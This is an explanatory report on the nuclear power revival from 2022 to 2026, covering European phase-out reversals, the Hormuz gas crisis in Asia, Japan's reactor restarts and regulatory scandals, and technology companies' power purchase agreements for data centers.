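The first important European decision also predates the invasion, by three weeks. On February 2, 2022, the European Commission proposed adding nuclear power to the EU taxonomy, a list of activities that investors may describe as environmentally sustainable. Among other conditions, a new plant needs its construction permit by 2045, and its country needs a detailed plan to have a repository for the most radioactive waste in operation by 2050. The proposal also covered some gas plants. In July the European Parliament rejected a motion to block it, by 328 votes to 278. Austria sued, and the EU's General Court rejected its case in September 2025. Adding nuclear power to the list removed an official mark of disapproval, although it did not oblige anyone to invest.

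At the 2023 UN climate summit in Dubai, 22 countries pledged to work toward tripling the world's nuclear capacity between 2020 and 2050. They included the United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, which had once voted for a phase-out. By the November 2025 summit, 33 countries had signed. The pledge is not binding. Tripling capacity from about 390 gigawatts to almost 1,200 would require adding more than 30 gigawatts every year until 2050, in addition to replacing any reactors that close. That is about as much as the world added in its record year, in the mid-1980s, and far more than the roughly 7 gigawatts it connected in 2024.

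Belgium reversed its nuclear phase-out in two steps. In March 2022 a coalition that included the Greens, who had helped to pass the phase-out law of 2003, agreed to keep two reactors running until 2035. In May 2025 parliament repealed the law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. The repeal allowed new reactors, but it did not keep open the old ones already due to close. Their owner, Engie, did not want to keep running them and shut two more before the end of the year, which left two reactors in operation at the start of 2026.

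Italy has moved from banning nuclear power to creating a legal framework for it. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) reports that the Chamber of Deputies passed an enabling law on June 4, 2026, by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate gave final approval on September 23 by 81 to 51. The law gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety and waste, but it does not authorize any reactors or name any sites. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) cites a June poll in which about 55 percent of Italians supported next-generation plants, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

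The Italian government wants small modular reactors. Industry estimates put a 300-megawatt unit at €3 billion to €6 billion, or €10,000 to €20,000 per kilowatt, excluding grid connections. Large Western projects that went badly over budget cost about the same per kilowatt. Michele Governatori, an adviser at the climate think tank ECCO, welcomed the legal framework but expected it to show how little interest private investors have in such reactors. Italy also has no permanent store for the waste from the four reactors it used to run.

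Spain may be the next country to abandon a nuclear phase-out. Its outgoing Socialist government planned to close reactors that supply about a fifth of the country's electricity. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) reports that conservative parties friendly to nuclear power won the general election of November 29, 2026, though energy did not decide the vote. Housing costs and inflation also hurt the government. A new government could reverse the plan even if few people voted on that question.

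### Germany, where opinion turned and policy did not

Germany closed three of its last six reactors at the end of 2021, when gas prices were already climbing. The other three were due to close a year later, but after Russia cut its gas deliveries, the government let them run through the winter. They shut down on April 15, 2023. By then support for nuclear power had been rising for at least a year. In the 2025 survey cited by the Bertelsmann Foundation, 55 percent of Germans supported a return to nuclear power and 36 percent opposed it.

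The Greens still oppose nuclear power, but according to the Bertelsmann Foundation they now talk more about the economic benefits of having left it. The foundation links the party's growing distance from public opinion to its fall from 15 to 11.6 percent of the vote between 2021 and 2025. That link is hard to establish, because the Greens also spent those years in an unpopular government and fought a bitter dispute over home heating. Robert Habeck, the Green minister who oversaw the last closures, has since conceded in a podcast interview that reactors kept in service could have supplied additional electricity at low cost, according to the news.de article *Robert Habeck*.

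Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democratic chancellor, has criticized the phase-out without reversing it. In January 2026 he told a business audience that it had been a "serious strategic mistake", according to Foro Nuclear's *Germany's Chancellor Merz says the nuclear phaseout was a "huge mistake"* (2026). Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026) reports that in March, with the Strait of Hormuz closed, he called the decision "irreversible" and said he regretted it. His energy minister, Katherina Reiche, called it a "huge mistake" the same month. The government's immediate response to the new shortage was more gas and possibly more coal, according to Defence24, a Polish news site.

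Merz also governs with the Social Democrats, who wrote the first phase-out law with the Greens and do not want to return to nuclear power. His government has made the politically easiest changes. In 2025 it told France it would stop resisting equal treatment of nuclear power and renewable energy in EU legislation.

Reopening the plants would be much harder. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts wrote to Merz that it was technically feasible. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) lists what they asked for, which also shows how much stands in the way:

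- The owners would have to stop dismantling the plants, which is under way at every site. At Gundremmingen, demolition crews blew up the two cooling towers in October 2025.
- Parliament would have to amend the Atomic Energy Act, which prohibits commercial reactors from producing power.
- The plants would need new permits and environmental assessments.
- Somebody would have to want to run them. The signatories write that the present owners have no interest under current rules, and that nuclear law keeps other investors away.

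The letter relies on a study by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a pro-nuclear association. The study concludes that up to 14 reactors could return and that their electricity would be cheap enough to attract investors without subsidies. Its timetable assumes that dismantling stops in January 2027. Both organizations favor nuclear power, and no company has yet offered to invest its own money based on these figures. Still, waiting makes reopening more expensive. A majority formed in Germany after the government had decided, while workers were dismantling the plants.

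### What the German phase-out cost

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha made the best-known estimate of the damage, in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022). They studied the closures that followed Fukushima, not those of 2023. Using hourly data from 2010 to 2017, they trained a machine-learning model to predict how much each power plant would run under given conditions, such as the level of demand. They then had the model predict how the same plants would have run if the closed reactors had still been producing. The difference between the two cases is the effect of the phase-out:

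*cost of the phase-out = extra fuel and imports + harm from extra air pollution + climate damage − savings from running fewer reactors*

Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The published article puts the cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 draft gave about $12 billion and roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year. The article compares these costs with the benefits of avoiding accidents and waste, and concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the probability or cost of an accident to justify the phase-out.

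German coal generation fell between 2010 and 2017 while renewable output roughly doubled, as defenders of the phase-out point out. This does not refute the study, which estimates how much further coal would have fallen if the reactors had stayed open. A better objection is that Germany might have built fewer wind and solar farms without the phase-out, whereas the calculation holds their number fixed. Many Germans accepted the cost of subsidizing renewable energy as part of a plan to replace nuclear power, and might otherwise have supported less of it. In that case the true cost of the phase-out is lower than the study's estimate, though nobody can say by how much.

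The climate part of the estimate is also open to question. The EU limits total emissions from its power plants and sells permits for them, so extra coal burned in Germany can mean less burned elsewhere. Deaths from local air pollution, which make up most of the total, are not offset as fully. The figures also can't be applied directly to the last three reactors. German coal generation fell sharply in 2023, the year they closed, as demand dropped and imports rose. Keeping them open would probably have reduced coal and gas burning further, but the damage from each closure may have differed from that of ten years earlier.

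### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The second crisis hit Asia directly. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have almost no gas of their own and can import it only by sea. *The Hormuz Energy Crisis Generates a Tailwind for Nuclear Energy*, Nakano's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts Asian energy prices from March 2026 onward at 50 to 100 percent above February's. Cargoes from outside the Gulf also became more expensive because fuel and insurance for ships cost more. On September 20, the speaker of Iran's parliament said the Strait of Hormuz would stay shut until Iran's conditions were met.

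In Europe, the new shortage reinforced a shift toward nuclear power that the Commission had already made. At a nuclear summit in Paris on March 10, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called it a "strategic mistake" for Europe to have turned away from nuclear power, according to Bloomberg's *EU Made ‘Mistake’ in Phasing Out Nuclear, Von Der Leyen Says* (2026). She noted that nuclear power's share of European electricity had fallen from a third in 1990 to about 15 percent. Von der Leyen had been a minister in the German government that decided on the phase-out in 2011, a decision that Merz called irreversible the same day she spoke. That day the Commission also presented a plan for small modular reactors, which it can hardly have written in the few days since the strait closed.

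South Korea could act quickly because it still had 26 reactors. In mid-March the government announced that it would raise their output from just under 70 percent of capacity to 80 percent and bring six reactors back early from maintenance. The fleet has a capacity of about 26 gigawatts, so the increase adds around 3 gigawatts of average output, as much as three large new reactors.

South Korea planned its new nuclear plants before the 2026 crisis. President Lee Jae Myung's party had tried to phase out nuclear power a few years earlier, but in January 2026 he confirmed two large reactors that his pro-nuclear predecessor had planned. In a government poll that month, 70 percent of respondents supported building them. In late June the state nuclear company chose a site in Yeongdeok, an east coast county that has never hosted a reactor. In an unofficial ballot there in 2015, about nine in ten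 of those who voted rejected an earlier project.

Taiwan could not increase nuclear output because it had closed its last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, in May 2025, ten months before the gas shortage began. The governing Democratic Progressive Party had opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). The party's phase-out plan relied on imported gas for half of the island's electricity, but Taiwan can store less than two weeks' supply. By the end of August 2026, the crisis had added more than NT$70 billion (about $2.15 billion) to the state utility Taipower's gas costs, according to *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026). Business groups called for a faster nuclear restart.

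Taiwanese voters have taken the pro-nuclear side in three referendums. In 2018 they repealed the 2025 legal deadline for ending nuclear power, but the government kept closing reactors. In August 2025 about 74 percent voted to restart the Maanshan plant, but the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. On November 28, 2026, voters approved a proposal to abolish the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) gives a preliminary count of 7.43 million votes to 4.56 million, or 62 percent in favor.

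Turnout, rather than the gas crisis, explains most of the different outcome in 2026. The 2026 vote took place alongside local elections, which a change in the law had made possible. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) reports turnout of 62.79 percent, up from 29.53 percent the year before. The share voting yes fell, although the two questions were not identical. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist quoted in ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), barely saw the issue in the campaign and thought the opposition Kuomintang had used it to bring out its own voters.

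Changes inside the governing party are better evidence that opinion has moved. In a poll from late March 2026 that Nakano cites, more than 47 percent of the party's supporters thought the advantages of nuclear plants outweighed the disadvantages, almost 14 points more than in March 2021. Much of that increase may have come before the strait closed. President Lai Ching-te has also said he would not rule out nuclear power, and gives energy resilience as one reason.

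The referendum does not by itself restart any reactor. Days before Maanshan closed, parliament had already allowed reactors to run for 60 years instead of 40. In March 2026, Taipower applied to reopen the plant, and the regulator finished reviewing the plan in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). Taipower still has to inspect the plant and assess its aging parts and earthquake resistance. The economics minister has given 2028 as the earliest restart date. After the vote, the cabinet repeated its three conditions for any restart: assured safety, a solution for the waste and a social consensus.

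## Japan from total shutdown to restart, 2011 to 2026

Taiwan's voters have asked for a restart like the one Japan began more than a decade ago. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's 54 reactors produced about 30 percent of its electricity. Fourteen months after the accident, none was running. The government at the time planned to end nuclear power in the 2030s, but it lost the December 2012 election to the Liberal Democratic Party, which wanted to keep using reactors. Japan therefore never had a phase-out law to repeal, and a reactor could restart once it met new safety rules and its host communities agreed.

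By October 2026, 15 reactors had returned to service since the accident, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). They do not all run at once. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that 11 were operating that September and 20 were offline, while utilities were dismantling more than 20 others.

### Deaths from dearer electricity

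Japan replaced its nuclear electricity mostly with imported fossil fuels. Its bill for liquefied natural gas rose from about $20 billion in 2010 to $70 billion in 2013, and households paid more for power.

The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi looked for deaths caused by those higher prices in a 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. Prices had risen by different amounts in different regions, by as much as 38 percent, partly because some utilities had relied more on reactors than others. The economists first estimated how much less electricity people used when it cost more. They then estimated whether very cold weather killed more people at times and in places where electricity was dearer, since people who heat their homes less are more exposed to the cold. In outline:

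*additional deaths = extra deaths in cold weather per unit of price increase × price increase × amount of cold weather*

They estimate that this caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have about 28 percent of the population. If the rate were the same nationwide, the total would be around 4,500, roughly twice the number of deaths that Fukushima Prefecture officials attribute to the evacuation and other hardships.

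That national figure is much less certain than the estimate for the cities. Many homes in the colder north heat with kerosene, so electricity prices may matter less there, although rural residents are also older. Even the estimate for the cities holds only if nothing else raised winter deaths in the regions where prices rose most. The government was urging people to save electricity in those years, and *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that its campaigns increased deaths on very hot days. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out air pollution from the extra coal, oil and gas. Japan also could not have avoided all of these deaths, because some reactors would have needed long checks after the accident under any policy.

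### Opinion moved once

The newspaper Asahi Shimbun has polled the public on restarts every year since 2013.

| Asahi poll | In favor of restarts | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 28% | 50–60% |
| 2022 | 38% | 47% |
| February 2023 | 51% | 42% |
| February 2024 | 50% | 35% |
| February 2026 | 51% | 35% |

The 2013 range for opposition comes from World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*, which gives it for the early polls as a group. For years about 30 percent of respondents favored restarts. Support had begun to rise by the 2022 poll, jumped by 13 points over the following year and then stopped rising. Opposition fell by another seven points by 2024, but it was the share giving no clear answer that grew, from 7 to 15 percent.

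Polls by the news agency Jiji Press show the same plateau. In July 2022, 48.4 percent of respondents supported restarts and 27.9 percent opposed them. *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (Jiji Press, 2025) reports 44.7 percent for and 26.1 percent against in December 2025. The drop in support is small enough to be chance. The share without an opinion rose from 23.8 to 29.2 percent. A yearly survey by the Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization, which provides public information on nuclear power, also found steady support and more uncertainty. Nagata (2026), in *Report on the Results of the Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy*, reports that about a third of respondents, a record share, answered "don't know" about the future use of nuclear power. The increase was especially marked among people under 25.

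Much of the jump probably came in the first half of 2022. That March, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine and with Tokyo facing possible power shortages, a poll in the business newspaper Nikkei found 53 percent in favor of restarts if safety could be ensured. Free Malaysia Today's *Most Japanese back nuclear power for first time since Fukushima* (2022) calls this the first such majority in more than a decade. Nikkei's result can't be compared directly with Asahi's or Jiji's because the mention of safety makes its question easier to agree with.

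Bad news has done little to lower support since then. On January 1, 2024, an earthquake on the Noto Peninsula damaged equipment at the idle Shika nuclear plant, and in January 2026 a utility admitted problems with its earthquake data. Asahi's polls about six weeks after each event found support almost unchanged. The 2026 poll was taken before the Strait of Hormuz closed, so it doesn't reflect any reaction to the resulting shortage.

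Support for restarts varied widely by sex and age in the Asahi Shimbun poll of February 2024. Sixty-four percent of men favored restarts, while women opposed them by 42 to 36 percent. Support was 73 percent among people aged 18 to 29, but half of those aged 70 or older were opposed. Respondents were also less willing to build reactors than to reopen them, and in 2023 they split 45 to 46 percent on new construction.

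### The policy turn

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida reversed course in August 2022, asking officials to consider new reactors and longer lives for old ones. His cabinet adopted the policy in February 2023, and parliament then allowed reactors to run past 60 years by not counting time spent idle for reviews or court orders. In 2022 Kishida had also promised to have nine reactors running by that winter and seven more by the following summer. He could not overrule the regulator or a governor to restart a reactor, and World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* records that he missed the target.

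The February 2025 energy plan dropped a promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible and called for its "maximum use". The plan aims for nuclear power to supply about 20 percent of electricity in 2040, up from 9.4 percent in fiscal 2024. Argus Media cites an industry estimate that utilities would need 5.5 gigawatts of new capacity to meet the government's goal, even with every existing reactor running.

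Party positions had also changed. In the 2012 election, many parties promised to end nuclear power. According to Jiji Press' *2026 POLLS* (2026), before the February 2026 election the main opposition alliance still wanted Japan to eventually stop depending on reactors but accepted restarts with local consent. The Communists and two other small parties continued to oppose nuclear power. The ruling coalition, under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, favored faster restarts.

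### What a reactor has to pass

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority, or NRA, replaced two bodies that had lost public confidence. Its rules, which took effect in July 2013, require operators to prepare for stronger earthquakes, higher tsunamis and a long loss of power. The NRA reviews a plant's basic design, then its detailed construction plans and operating procedures, and inspects the plant before and after start-up.

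Sendai 1, the first reactor to return under these rules, restarted about two years after its application. Approval of Tomari 3's basic design took 12 years. In 2024 the NRA rejected Tsuruga 2 because an active fault might run beneath it.

The required upgrades cost between $700 million and $1 billion per reactor, regardless of size, so many small, old reactors were not worth saving. Shikoku Electric retired the 538-megawatt Ikata 1 in 2016 rather than spend an estimated 170 billion yen, then about $1.5 billion, on extending its life. Public fear was behind the stricter rules, but owners of such plants based their decisions on whether the remaining years of output would pay for the upgrades.

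Plants must meet further requirements after approval. Each needs a separate facility from which staff could cool the reactor after a terrorist attack, such as a deliberate aircraft crash. In April 2019 the NRA refused to extend the deadlines for building these facilities. Mihama 3 restarted in June 2021, had to stop in October because its facility was late, and restarted in September 2022. Boiling-water reactors, the type at Fukushima, must also have filtered vents to relieve pressure in an accident. No boiling-water reactor restarted until October 2024, and 12 of the 15 reactors that have restarted are pressurized-water reactors.

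In practice, national governments have treated the consent of the prefecture and municipalities that host a plant as necessary for a restart, although no statute gives local authorities a veto. Utilities also have safety agreements with these host governments. Other towns within 30 kilometers have to prepare for an evacuation but usually have less say.

Residents can also go to court at any stage. In March 2016 a court in Otsu ordered Kansai Electric to stop Takahama 3, weeks after it restarted, and to keep Takahama 4 offline. A higher court lifted the order a year later. In March 2021 a court in Mito barred the Tokai 2 reactor from running because evacuation plans for the more than 900,000 people living within 30 kilometers were inadequate. The owner appealed. These cases make restarts less certain, because a single court can stop a reactor that the NRA has approved as safe.

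### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6

The hardest test of this process was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant owned by Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which also owns the wrecked reactors at Fukushima. The plant, on the coast of Niigata Prefecture, has seven reactors and the largest capacity of any nuclear plant in the world, and it supplies electricity to the Tokyo area. Reactor 6 stopped for a periodic inspection in March 2012 and stayed offline for almost 14 years.

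TEPCO applied for the safety review in September 2013. The NRA gave units 6 and 7 its permission in December 2017, after also examining whether TEPCO was fit to run a nuclear plant.

In January 2021 a series of security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa began to come to light. An employee had entered the central control room using a colleague's identity card, and intruder detectors had been out of order. That April the NRA prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, so the company could not load a reactor. The ban lasted until December 27, 2023. Six months later, Governor Hanazumi wrote in a request to the national government, *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所における安全対策の徹底及び実効性のある原子力防災対策の構築等に関する要望* (2024), that these and many other incidents had badly damaged residents' trust in TEPCO.

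TEPCO first prepared unit 7 and loaded its fuel in April 2024. But it could not finish that unit's anti-terrorism facility by the October 2025 deadline, so it removed the fuel and turned to unit 6, whose deadline is September 2029. By June 2025 unit 6 had its fuel and mainly needed the prefecture's consent, which came at the end of the year.

Operators started Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 on the evening of January 21, 2026. Hours later, an alarm went off while they were withdrawing control rods, and they shut the reactor down. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the alarm had detected a change in electrical current that was still within the safe range, and TEPCO changed the setting. Operators successfully restarted the reactor on February 9. It entered commercial operation on April 16, about 50 days later than planned, and was the first TEPCO reactor to do so since the accident (Dalton,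 2026, *Japan’s Kashiwazaki Kariwa-6 Resumes Commercial Operation After More Than 14 Years Offline*).

### How Niigata said yes

In September 2025 Niigata Prefecture mailed a questionnaire to 6,000 adults across the prefecture, and 3,360 replied. Nagaoka City, near the plant, included the prefecture-wide results in a briefing for its council, *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所について* (2025).

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
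|---|---|---|
| The conditions for a restart are currently met | 37% | 60% |
| I am worried about TEPCO running the plant | 69% | 30% |
| The plant should not restart, whatever measures are taken | 48% | 50% |

Although 60 percent of residents thought the plant was not ready, only 48 percent rejected the restart under all circumstances, so at least a tenth held the first view without ruling out a restart. Some news reports presented the whole 60 percent as opponents. From the same results, the governor, Hideyo Hanazumi, could find either a majority against restarting now or a bare majority open to restarting someday.

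Hanazumi announced on November 21 that he would accept the restart. He argued that he could not reasonably keep blocking a reactor that had passed the NRA's review. He also pointed out that people who knew more about the plant's safety measures were more likely to think the conditions were met, and concluded that approval would spread as the authorities informed more people.

The survey only weakly supports that forecast. In figures from Niigata Prefecture, 35 percent of residents who knew of none of the listed safety measures thought the conditions were met, compared with 33 percent of those who knew of one or two and 36 percent of those who knew of three or four. The share was clearly higher, at 46 percent, only among those who knew of five or six, and people who already favor the plant may pay more attention to what TEPCO has built there. The national government had also just tried informing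 people. Between November 2024 and February 2025, it ran newspaper, television and online advertisements and held meetings in 28 municipalities, which 562 people attended, according to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *新潟県内における広報事業の効果についての調査結果* (2025).

Local differences in opinion also helped the restart. Jiji Press' *Many Locals Oppose Kashiwazaki-Kariwa N-Plant Restart* (2025) reports that 53 percent in the neighboring cities of Nagaoka and Ojiya wanted the plant to stay shut whatever measures were taken, compared with 40 percent in Kashiwazaki and 33 percent in Kariwa, the city and village where it stands. The plant employs about 6,600 people, including contractors, and the prefecture shares its nuclear fuel tax only with those two municipalities. Their mayors had agreed to the restart in 2024. Nagaoka, which has more than three times Kashiwazaki's population, faces some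 of the same danger from the restart but had no equivalent power to refuse it.

Campaigners had collected more than 150,000 signatures for a Niigata prefectural referendum on the question (Ogiso 2025, *2025年 新潟県民投票運動の報告*), but the assembly rejected the proposal in April 2025. Liberal Democratic Party members argued that the issue was too complex for a referendum, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. In 1996 residents of Maki, a town in Niigata, had voted against a planned nuclear plant in a local referendum, and the utility eventually dropped the plan.

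Money made it easier for Niigata to agree. In August 2025 the national government extended development aid from municipalities within 10 kilometers of a nuclear plant to those within 30, and it later promised to pay in full for evacuation roads. TEPCO pledged about 100 billion yen ($640 million) over ten years for businesses and jobs in Niigata. The company has said it can save about that much in one year by running a single reactor, according to Argus Media's *Japan's Niigata assembly backs Tepco's nuclear return* (2025). TEPCO also said it would consider closing two of the plant's seven reactors, units 1 and 2.

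Hanazumi then asked the assembly, rather than the voters, whether he should stay in office after this decision. On December 22 a majority led by the Liberal Democratic Party passed a resolution of confidence in him, attached to a 31-million-yen budget for publicity and other work on the restart. The next day he gave the national government Niigata's consent.

This procedure can reasonably be defended, since the governor and the assembly are elected, the prefecture had examined the plant's safety for years, and half of residents did not rule out a restart. But the authorities asked residents whether the conditions were met, most said they were not, and the authorities went ahead anyway, expecting people to accept the restart eventually. In a news report carried by The Jerusalem Post, Ayako Oga, a farmer who fled the area around the Fukushima plant and settled in Niigata, says that people like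 her know the risk of an accident firsthand and cannot dismiss it.

The state has been slow to deliver what Hanazumi requested in return, including better evacuation routes and more shelters. In November 2026, seven months after unit 6 began commercial operation, it had not completed work at any of 88 places on the evacuation routes. It had begun projects at 24 of about 50 planned shelters, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026). The shelters are not yet overdue, because the state gave itself five years for them.

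### The earthquake data at Hamaoka

The public accepts restarts partly because it trusts that the NRA has checked each plant. A scandal at Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest utility, showed how much those checks depend on honest data from the companies. Chubu's Hamaoka plant stands on a coast where scientists expect a very large earthquake, and the company's applications to restart units 3 and 4, filed in 2014 and 2015, were still pending.

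To test such a design, engineers simulate many possible patterns of ground shaking. Chubu told the NRA that it had generated sets of 20 patterns and chosen the one closest to the average as representative. But employees first picked the pattern they wanted, then selected 19 others that made it look average. Choosing a mild pattern this way can make a plant appear to need less protection than it does. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that outside lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other improper conduct in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

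The manipulation began by 2012, and managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The investigators found that senior management had pressured staff over delays to the restart. A whistleblower's tip exposed the manipulation, and the NRA suspended its review in December 2025. In September 2026 Chubu's president and chairman resigned and the company withdrew both applications, though it intends to apply again.

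Because the long review had kept both reactors shut, no running plant relied on protections based on the falsified figures. But the NRA had examined Chubu's applications for more than a decade without uncovering the method. If other utilities have also falsified figures, the NRA's approval is weaker evidence of safety than it appears to the public. No such falsification has come to light at the 15 reactors in service.

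### Fuel, construction and engineers

Restarts also produce more spent fuel, and Japan has not chosen a site for a final repository. It plans to reprocess the fuel at Rokkasho, in the far north. The Rokkasho plant was originally due to open in 1997, but its operator has postponed the opening more than two dozen times. In October 2025 TEPCO moved 138 fuel assemblies from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa to a temporary store in the north, without publishing a plan for further shipments. Even among Nagaoka residents who were not concerned about TEPCO running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 79 percent considered the growing amount of spent fuel a problem.

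In November 2026 TEPCO announced that construction of the anti-terrorism facility for unit 7, its next reactor due to restart, was behind schedule, which will delay the reactor's return by more than a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). TEPCO had previously expected to finish the facility in August 2029. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり* (2026) reports uneven concrete in some of the main structures and a revised schedule for unit 6's facility as well. Unit 6, which took almost 14 years to restart, will have to shut down again if TEPCO misses its 2029 deadline.

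Japan is also training fewer people to run and build reactors. University nuclear programs had 673 students at their peak, 317 before the accident and 177 in 2024. Almost three-quarters of that decline came before 2011, so fear after Fukushima cannot be the main reason. Still, enrollment fell by another 44 percent after the accident and was at its lowest in 2024, a year after a majority had come to support restarts. Young adults are the age group most in favor of restarts, but few are choosing careers in nuclear power.

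## Technology companies as buyers of nuclear power, 2023 to 2026

Like Japan's idle reactors, which also needed their neighbors' consent, closed American plants needed a regulator's approval to restart. Above all, though, they needed a customer willing to pay more for their electricity. From 2023 on, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta became such customers because they needed power for the data centers that run cloud services and AI. By the end of November 2026, three closed American plants were preparing to restart, two of them under contract to technology companies, but none had resumed generating electricity.

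### Why data centers want steady power

A data center uses electricity day and night, because its chips are so expensive that the owner loses money whenever they sit idle. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, and burning gas would make it harder for the four companies to keep their public emissions pledges. Reactors avoid both problems, but each one stops for several weeks every 18 to 24 months to refuel, so the data center still depends on the rest of the grid.

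These companies can also afford to pay more than most customers. Building and equipping a one-gigawatt AI campus costs roughly $50 billion. Paying an extra $30 per megawatt-hour for its electricity would add about $260 million a year, or half a percent of the cost of the campus. McDermott (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* that the companies behind two of the restarts will pay a premium for large amounts of carbon-free power.

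### How a power purchase agreement works

In a power purchase agreement, a customer promises to buy a plant's electricity for many years on agreed terms, often at a fixed price. The electricity normally flows into the public grid, and the data center draws its supply from the same grid. What the contract changes is who gains and who loses when prices move:

*buyer's gain = (market price − contract price) × electricity delivered*

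When the market price falls below the contract price, the buyer overpays. The buyer has therefore taken on the risk of low electricity prices, which closed many American reactors, and the owner has given up the chance to earn more if prices rise. The owner keeps the engineering risk, because it has no electricity to sell if the plant opens late or breaks down.

Microsoft's contract for the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shows how this helps a closed plant borrow money. The owner, Constellation Energy, announced the 20-year deal in September 2024 and renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center. The reactor has a capacity of 835 megawatts, so at the usual 90 percent use it would produce:

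*835 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year*

A campus that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses almost 8.8 million megawatt-hours, so Crane would cover about three quarters of its needs.

The price is not public, but the law firm Pillsbury's *Nuclear-Powered Data Center Tracker* (2026) puts it at about $100 per megawatt-hour, or about $660 million a year. When the reactor closed in 2019, wholesale electricity in the region averaged less than $30 per megawatt-hour, so the same output would have earned under $200 million. Running a single-reactor plant costs very roughly $45 per megawatt-hour, or $300 million a year. On these figures, the plant lost money in 2019 but would now have about $360 million a year left after running costs. That would repay the planned $1.6 billion cost of the restart in less than five years, before interest and taxes.

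Because of Microsoft's contract with Constellation, a lender doesn't have to guess the price of electricity in the 2030s and 2040s, and mainly has to trust that the reactor will work and that Microsoft will pay. If market prices fell to $40 per megawatt-hour, Microsoft would overpay by about $400 million a year, but Constellation could still repay its debts.

In November 2025 the federal government lent Constellation $1 billion for the project (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania*, 2025). The loan reduces the company's financing costs, according to CBS News' *Department of Energy loaning $1 billion*. Each percentage point off the interest rate saves $10 million a year at first. These savings help but are small compared with the revenue from Microsoft, and Constellation had committed to the restart 14 months before it got the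 loan.

### What the companies have agreed to buy

The early deals were modest. In June 2023 Microsoft arranged for Constellation to match part of a Virginia data center's electricity use with nuclear power, hour by hour. In March 2024 Amazon bought a data center site next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Much larger agreements followed, and Couture and van de Wiel have collected their sizes and supply dates.

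| Source of power | Buyer | Plant or developer | Agreed | Gigawatts | Supply due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running plant | Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | 2024, enlarged 2025 | 1.9 | 2029 |
| Running plant | Meta | Clinton, Illinois | 2025 | 1.1 | 2027 |
| Running plants and upgrades | Meta | Vistra plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | 2026 | 2.6 | from 2027 |
| Restart | Microsoft | Crane, Pennsylvania | 2024 | 0.8 | late 2027 |
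| Restart | Google | Duane Arnold, Iowa | 2025 | 0.6 | early 2029 |
| Reactors not yet built | Amazon | X-energy | 2024 | 5 (target) | by 2039 |
| Reactors not yet built | Google | Kairos Power | 2024 | 0.5 | by 2035 |
| Reactors not yet built | Meta | TerraPower and Oklo | 2026 | up to 4 | by 2035 |

Meta's announced total of up to 6.6 gigawatts covers the Vistra plants, TerraPower and Oklo, but does not include Clinton. More than half of the capacity in the table would come from reactors that have not been built.

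Buying from a running plant adds little electricity to the grid, but it can keep the plant open. Clinton's owner once planned to close it for economic reasons. Illinois rescued it with credits, funded by electricity customers, that run out in mid-2027. World Nuclear News' *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal* reports that Meta's purchases begin in June 2027 and that upgrades will add 30 megawatts. Power Technology points out that Meta is taking over a cost that Illinois households used to share. But prices have risen so much since the rescue that Clinton might have found another buyer or survived without one.

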